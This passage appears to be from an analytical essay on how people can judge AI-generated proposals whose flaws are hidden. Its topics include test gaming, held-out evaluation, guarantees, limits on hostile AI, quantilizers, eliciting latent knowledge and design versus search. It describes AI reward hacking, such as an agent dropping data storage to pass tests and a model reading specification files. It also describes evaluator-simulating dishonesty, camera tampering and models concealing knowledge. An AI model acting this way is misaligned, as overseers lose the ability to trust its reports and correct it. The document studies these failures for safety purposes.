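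Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes are fairly harmless because the assistant has no incentive to distort them. I think this is right about what the assistant says, but it is less reassuring about what the assistant recommends. If the simulator wrongly assumes throughout training that cheap laptops last ten years, evaluators will reward the assistant for recommending them, even if it describes them honestly, and it will learn to recommend them more often.

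A simulation also has to stop after some number of steps, *N*. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping shrinks as *N* grows, if each step counts for a fixed fraction γ of the one before. The error is at most γᴺ⁺¹ times the largest possible difference between two outcomes. For a simulation of 50 steps, that is at most 0.5% of the difference when γ is 0.9, but it can be 60% when γ is 0.99. Someone who cares a lot about the distant future therefore needs a much longer simulation. The theorem also assumes that the simulation is accurate up to the point where it stops.

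They accept that a simple query to a model may not capture long causal chains. Shoppers can at least compare some predictions with real purchases, but people judging a forecast of how a city plan will work out in fifty years face Christiano's problem of not knowing whether accuracy on short forecasts carries over to long ones.

### Results that arrive too late

Real outcomes avoid the simulator's errors but can take years to arrive. Cao and Yang (2026) observe in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that AI has advanced fastest where checking is easy and automatic, as in code and mathematics. A biological hypothesis may need months of experiments, and a drug candidate may need years of trials. If each result takes two years, a generator gets five rounds of feedback in a decade.

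Cao and Yang call this delay a serious bottleneck but do not consider it the main obstacle to open-ended innovation. With a drug, people know what success would look like. They see a deeper difficulty in judging a new concept, such as entropy or the gene, because its value shows only in the later theories and technologies it makes possible. No present test could measure that value, however long it ran.

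They support their argument with historical examples, not an experiment, and it concerns what AI would need to innovate without guidance. For a person choosing between proposals, I think delay alone is often enough of an obstacle, because the attribute is hidden when they choose, even if everybody agrees on how to measure it later. Delay also pushes people to judge drugs or city plans by some early sign of success, and the generator can then learn to produce that sign.

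### What happens to a test once the generator is optimized for it

Suppose 20% of a generator's patches contain a certain flaw, and the developer finds a test that catches three quarters of the flawed patches and never rejects a sound one. Of 100 patches, 85 pass, and 5 of those are flawed. A pass therefore lowers the chance of the flaw from 20% to about 6%.

Now suppose the company trains the generator on the test until every patch passes. The generator may have learned to avoid the flaw, which makes the flaw rate zero. It may have learned to avoid only the flawed patches that the test would have caught, which leaves the rate at about 6%. Or it may have learned to write the flaw in ways the test misses, and the rate could be anything. The developer sees a pass in every case, so she can no longer use the test to distinguish between patches or to find out which of these things happened.

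Retrying has a milder effect than training. If the generator writes each patch independently until one passes, 6% of the patches it submits are flawed, no matter how many it tried, because choosing by test result does not change how common the flaw is among patches that pass. If the generator instead reads the failure message and edits the patch until the message disappears, it is searching for whatever satisfies the test, and the 6% no longer applies.

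Such a search can exploit anything the tests leave out. Lorica mentions a coding agent that passed the tests after making a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data.

Ratings lost their value in this way in the shopping experiment. After the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, simulated shoppers mostly gave it the top score of 5, whether its advice was good or bad. In the human study, first ratings correlated detectably with the true score for the assistant trained on simulated outcomes, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. With about 100 people in each group, the study could have missed a weak correlation.

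Formal proofs are harder to game. If the checker is sound, a proven statement is true however hard the generator worked to get it accepted. The generator can still exploit what the proof does not settle, such as an ambiguous specification, a bug in the checker, or an attribute the statement does not cover.

### When held-out tests help

A held-out test is one that nobody uses to train the generator or steer its search. The generator should do well on held-out tests for a flaw if it has learned to avoid that flaw, and worse if it has only learned the old tests.

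Liang and colleagues tested their models on three public benchmarks that were not used in training. The assistant trained on immediate ratings mostly did worse on these than the original model, even though those ratings rose during training. On one set of questions designed to catch made-up answers, its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%, while the version trained on simulated outcomes scored 58%.

The generator must not be able to access a held-out test. In Zietsman's third experiment, Gemini opened the specification files on the computer before answering, so Zietsman had to run it again without access to them. Keeping the questions private helps. For example, the research group Epoch AI reports scores from a leaderboard of AI-written Lean proofs that uses a private set of 100 problems.

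Even a private test becomes less reliable if people repeatedly use it to choose between systems. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of its generator, each of which can solve half of all such problems, and releases the one with the best score on 100 private problems. Chance moves each score by about 5 points, so if the errors are independent, the winner will score about 59% on average. This score is inflated because the company picked the highest of 20, even though no version had seen the problems. On a fresh set of problems, the winner would score about 50%.

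New questions about the same attribute also do not expose attributes that neither set of tests covers. If the developer splits her tests for email delivery, single use and expiry in half and hides one half from the generator, the guessable links will pass both halves.

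## Relying on the proposer when the proposal cannot be inspected

Most patients cannot tell whether a surgeon's plan is sound, and few homeowners can check an engineer's calculations. They still choose among such proposals, usually with good results, which is a serious objection to worrying about AI proposals. If the developer with the web shop can sensibly rely on an accountant whose work she does not understand, perhaps she can rely on her generator in the same way.

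A selector who cannot inspect a patch can instead judge the generator that proposed it. This can help with attributes she will never detect in a single patch. Choosing among one generator's patches does not change how often patches of a given appearance are flawed, but she can switch to a generator whose patches are flawed less often.

### Why people can often rely on professionals

A surgeon has usually done the same operation many times, alongside colleagues who would notice a disaster. Patients can sue, and a licensing board can end the surgeon's career. Surgeons also understand much that patients never say, such as that they don't want a cure for back pain that leaves them unable to walk. And surgeons mostly offer a few standard operations, rather than searching thousands of variations for the one a patient will find most appealing.

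These protections are imperfect, as investors who relied on credit-rating agencies discovered. An AI generator has only some of them. It has no license or savings to lose, though the company behind it may. It has probably learned from human writing much of what people take for granted, but its training may have rewarded it for pleasing people who could not see its mistakes. It can also search far more widely than any surgeon.

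### Track records and guarantees

An AI generator is in some ways easier to judge than a surgeon. An expert can have it write hundreds of patches and audit them all to estimate how often they have guessable links. Every shop that uses the same model also adds to the evidence about it, whereas one surgeon's results are little evidence of how another will perform.

A proposer's track record covers only attributes that somebody was able to check. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a car's brake pads. If the new pads work well, the mechanic is competent at fitting them, but the replacement may have been unnecessary. Comparing mechanics does not settle this, because their customers drive differently. Levy notes that a fair comparison would need a wide sample of drivers, randomly assigned to mechanics. Such an experiment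 is much easier with AI, since a company can give the same jobs to several generators and have experts examine the results. The company would have to repeat the experiment whenever it updated a model, and a good record on small patches might not carry over to large ones.

A guarantee shifts some of the risk to the proposer. A roofer who promises to repair any leak for ten years loses money by doing bad work, so the promise is useful even to a customer who knows nothing about roofs. But the guarantee only works if the customer notices the leak. Suppose an AI company promises to pay for any damage its patches cause, but only one flaw in ten leads to a successful claim. If the flaws are equally harmful, the company bears a tenth of the cost, which weakens its incentive to prevent them.

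The company must also be able to pay. A generator's bad habit can put the same flaw in thousands of shops, many more than a single human engineer would serve. If attackers exploit them all in the same week, the claims may bankrupt the company, much as a nationwide fall in house prices damaged many CDOs at once. The developer can rely on a guarantee without knowing whether a patch is sound, provided she knows that she or someone else would notice the harm, trace it to the patch and collect the money.

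### How a novice can recognize an expert

A developer who cannot audit patches herself may ask an expert which generator to use, but then she has to choose the expert. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) addresses how a layperson can decide which of two rival experts is more credible. According to Levy, it offers five kinds of evidence: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, whether other experts agree, what people who assess experts think of them, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right.

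Levy thinks debate performance, agreement among experts, outside assessments, the absence of a personal stake and track records are good signs of expertise, but that novices need expertise to apply them when a dispute persists. A skilled debater can sound better than a real expert. Agreement is weak evidence if the experts are merely copying each other, yet scientists have to rely on each other's work, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell when they rely on it too much. A novice who asks someone else to assess the experts must first decide which assessors to trust. Both sides in a dispute may have something to gain, and they may disagree even about whose past predictions came true.

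The same difficulties apply to AI systems. A model may defend its patch fluently because training rewarded fluent defenses, and agreement among copies of one model is only weak evidence that the patch is good.

Levy concludes that people use Goldman's criteria mainly to extend trust they already have. A developer who trusts a security researcher can reasonably trust the generator the researcher recommends. If she trusts nobody in the field, or the wrong people, she cannot rely on the criteria to correct this. Levy's argument is mainly about lasting disputes, such as the one over climate change, and he accepts that a record of successful repairs can help someone choose a mechanic.

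John Wentworth argues in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* that money cannot buy expertise when non-experts cannot distinguish it from noise. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774, the same year a dairy farmer used cowpox to protect his own family from the disease. The king could have paid for any remedy, but thousands of healers claimed to offer protection, and he could not tell which claims were true.

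But a king who does not understand immunity can still notice who catches smallpox. He could have paid for a trial of the competing remedies and compared the results. A buyer can therefore sometimes pay for a track record, if he knows which outcome to look for and can recognize it. The developer could pay attackers to test patches from several generators, but she could not run a trial to compare the effects two city plans would have in fifty years.

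*Evaluating expertise* also suggests examining how an expert reaches conclusions. This can help when the expert has no track record, and it can show how far the expertise extends. Examining an AI generator this way means questioning it or studying its internal workings.

### Limiting what an AI system knows and how much it may do

The developer can also limit the damage an untrustworthy generator could do, for example by requiring every patch to use an approved library. Fudenberg and Liang (2026) analyze two such limits in *Friend or Foe*. In their model, a designer lets an AI system decide which patients get a treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows how many people in each group the treatment would help, but not which people. The designer also doesn't know whether the AI system pursues the designer's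 goal or its exact opposite, and can't verify how the system uses its information.

One limit is a quota, which fixes how many people in each group the system treats. The other restricts the data the system receives about each patient. For example, the designer could withhold some data or replace exact measurements with broad categories.

Suppose a treatment would help 400 of 900 young patients and harm the other 500. Without AI, the best policy is to treat nobody. An AI system with full information and a quota of 400 treats the 400 who benefit if it shares the designer's goal. If it has the opposite goal, it treats 400 of the 500 whom the treatment harms. Without the quota, it could harm all 500.

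Now suppose the designer restricts the data so that the treatment helps at least a third of the patients in any subgroup the system can distinguish. At best, the system can then pick out 150 patients who would all benefit. Of the other 750, 250 would benefit. The designer sets the quota at 150. The worst a hostile system can do is treat 150 of the 750, helping 50 and harming 100.

| Policy | Result if the system shares the goal | Result if it has the opposite goal |
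|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Quota of 400, full information | +400 | −400 |
| Quota of 150, restricted information | +150 | −50 |

Fudenberg and Liang prove that with full information, every unit of best-case gain comes with at least one unit of worst-case loss, whatever the quota. Quotas limit how much the designer can lose but do not improve this ratio. Restricting the information does improve it, and in the example gives three units of possible gain for each unit of possible loss. A designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case a weight of 3/8 would value the full-information policy at −100, which is worse than treating nobody, and the restricted policy at +25, which is better.

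The restriction should work in only one direction. If a treatment helps fewer than half of a group, the system should be able to identify the people who would clearly benefit, but not the people the treatment would clearly harm. If the treatment helps more than half, the default is to treat everyone, and the system should be able to identify those who clearly should not get it.

Fudenberg and Liang also find that a designer should rely on AI first in groups where the treatment helps about half the people. In their example, the treatment helps 44% of the youngest group, 70% of the middle group and 10% of the oldest. As designers become more cautious, they stop relying on the system for the oldest group first and the youngest group last. When only 10% benefit and the system is hostile, no restriction can guarantee that more than 10% of treated patients will benefit.

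The designer needs to know the success rate in each group and the most that the data could reveal, but not who benefits. The second is hard to know because a capable system may infer more from harmless-looking data than the designer expects. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the designer can set these bounds freely and leave deriving them from real data to future work.

Their model also covers a series of yes-or-no decisions, each with a known maximum harm. The developer could similarly limit how many files a patch may change, or withhold her customers' data from the generator, but one changed file can still expose every account.

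### Picking a good option instead of the best one

Surgeons who mostly offer standard operations protect their patients by choosing from options with a known history and rarely proposing extreme ones. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 paper, applies a similar principle to an AI system. It starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their original probabilities.

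If the base distribution gives an action *a* probability *D*(*a*), a quantilizer picks it with probability *Q*(*a*), which is at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. Let *c*(*a*) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying by this cost and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that picking from the top 10% has an expected cost of at most ten times that of the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most a hundred times. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the institute that Karnofsky criticized under its earlier name.) The bound is attractive for hidden attributes because it holds for every such cost at once, including those nobody has thought of.

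Suppose one in 10,000 patches by experienced programmers has a disastrous flaw that also makes it look better than any sound patch. Someone who takes the best-looking of 100,000 patches will almost certainly get a flawed one. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% will get one at most once in 1,000 picks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is probably safe even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple.

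A similar guarantee holds when the developer picks one of eight independent patches. However she chooses, her patch is at most eight times as likely as a random patch to have a given flaw. This is useful if the flaw is very rare among the generator's patches, but not if training has made it common.

A quantilizer has the same limitation. If half the programmers' patches use an unsound library, the guarantee is useless, because ten times 50% is more than 100%. The developer needs a source of patches whose average harm would still be acceptable if multiplied by ten, though she does not need to know which patches are flawed. *Embedded Agency* therefore raises the question of where trusted distributions come from.

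The guarantee also weakens over repeated choices. If a system writes a patch in six steps and quantilizes each step separately with a *q* of 10%, a particular combination of steps can become up to a million times as likely as it would be without quantilizing. Quantilizing whole patches instead avoids this but requires a trusted distribution of whole patches.

Ordinary actions may do great good as well as great harm. Their average result may then be fine even though their average harm is high, and a quantilizer could keep the harm while losing the good. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that the quantilizer's guarantee fails if the score can underrate actions without limit, because the hidden benefits could then offset any amount of hidden harm in the average.

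Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games, each with a faulty score. In one, a simulated hopping robot was scored on leaning forward, although the goal was to move forward without falling. Systems trained to maximize the score learned to lean forward and fall over. The quantilizers imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and they met the true goal better than the maximizers in all three games.

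In the hopping game, a strict quantilizer did much better than a system that imitated all the demonstrations. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than that system in the other two games, including video pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers had only samples of human play and imitated them imperfectly, so they did not fully satisfy the theory's assumptions.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making AI systems optimize less strongly would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a milder option, which is to lower the scores of responses unlike the model's usual ones and still choose the highest-scoring response. This relies on the scores being accurate for typical responses, so it would not help the developer if typical patches used the unsound library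 and she rated them highly.

### Asking the generator what it knows

Just as a patient can ask a surgeon what might go wrong, the developer can ask her generator whether anyone could guess the reset links. The generator may contain the answer, but it is hard to train it to give that answer rather than whichever one she would find believable.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many sequences of actions and predicts what a camera in the vault would show after each one. The actions are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video looks good to them. One sequence might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still show a diamond on its pedestal.

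To predict that video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering. The researchers therefore want to add a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. More cameras might help, but the researchers doubt they would be enough against a sufficiently sophisticated system, and they do not want to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

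The obvious way to train the reporter is on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. It might then learn to translate what the system represents into human terms. Christiano and colleagues call such a reporter a direct translator. If the system represents what is at each position in the room, for instance, a direct translator would look up where the diamond is. But the reporter might instead learn to predict what a person would conclude from the video, which would make it a human simulator.

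Both reporters give the same answers whenever people are right, so correctly labeled training examples cannot distinguish them. If people make mistakes in training, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistakes. The important difference appears only when the camera fools people. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

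Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if the AI system considers it the most probable one, whether or not it is true. If evaluators make mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that would earn the highest possible reward in all circumstances is dishonest, because it repeats what the evaluators believe.

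Even if the evaluators make no mistakes in training, they may make some later. In that case, training that does not distinguish between equally successful systems *may* produce one that simulates the evaluators. In one of the paper's examples, a system learns from an engineer's labels to label code as correct or incorrect. Even if every training label is right, the system may learn to predict the engineer's opinion, which is wrong about code with subtle flaws.

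The result means that training can succeed but is not certain to, and it does not show how often training fails. It applies only to training based solely on a system's behavior, so it does not rule out methods that examine the system's internal workings or favor honest systems for some other reason. Christiano and colleagues tried several ways of favoring the direct translator and found a possible failure for each one. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, and they assume that people and the AI system describe the world with the same set of variables, so their work does not address concepts that the system has and people lack.

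### What questioning can achieve in 2026

Researchers can already extract some information that models tend to withhold. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese language models that often give false answers about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they contain the facts. The researchers tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions and judged the answers against more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model.

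Several methods made the answers more truthful. In one, the model continued a transcript in which a censored AI avoids the question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer it. Showing a model examples of truthful answers also helped, as did training it to be honest about unrelated subjects. The strongest methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed all the false answers.

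When asked, the models were also good at judging whether their own answers were false, and did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, were about as accurate and took less compute to run, even though they were trained on unrelated statements.

This is encouraging, but Casademunt and colleagues already had the right answers, which they used to choose their prompts and measure their success. They also selected questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully. The developer could try the same methods on code that an expert has audited, but she would then have to assume that the methods work equally well on flaws the expert cannot find. Since she cannot check the hidden attribute, she needs known answers to similar questions and a reason to think that honesty on those questions carries over to the hidden attribute.

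Questioning may be less effective with more capable models. *Seamless Deception* (2026) reports that larger language models are better at concealing knowledge. It recommends giving auditors access to a model's weights because questions alone are not a reliable check.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes teaching a model how its answers should vary with the quality of the oversight, then asking it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. Training includes no such evaluator, so the method depends on the model extrapolating correctly from weaker ones. If the training depends only on the model's behavior, the theorem of Friedl and colleagues seems to apply to it too.

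### Understanding AI systems instead of searching for them

In 2020, Alex Flint argued that these difficulties come from the way people build AI systems. His *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* imagines a world with machine learning where no one has discovered Newton's laws. People there train a model to predict the planets' positions, and they want it to explain why the planets move as they do. They cannot check the explanation against laws they do not know, so they reward explanations that are short and plausible, and the model learns to produce these whether or not they are true.

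Flint describes machine learning as a search in which people define a large set of possible systems, write a test and look for a system that scores well on it. This works when a good system is easier to recognize than to design, but honesty is hard to recognize from outside. He points out that people do not make most things this way. A chopstick factory would be strange if one department made sticks of random shapes and another sent back only a score. People design airplanes, microwaves and railroads from an understanding of how they work, and Flint wanted AI research to do more of this.

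Christiano agreed that design's success in other fields was a reason for hope, but replied that search was performing far better in AI. He thought AI systems might eventually do the designing, which could narrow the gap, but he preferred to prepare for the case in which people keep relying on search.

Other commenters doubted that design would be enough. Even if people understood every part of an AI system, it would gain knowledge that nobody had designed once it read a book. Flint accepted that a well-designed system would probably still use search to understand the world and make plans. A commenter who worked on a design with a readable, hand-written learning algorithm said that the safety problems, including inaccessible information, remained very hard.

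If the generator were built this way, the developer would have to judge whether its design makes it report flaws honestly, instead of whether each patch is sound. She would probably need an expert's help, but the expert could judge the design once for many patches. If AI systems produced the design, as Christiano suggested, the expert would have to judge another AI proposal, and its important attributes might be hidden too.
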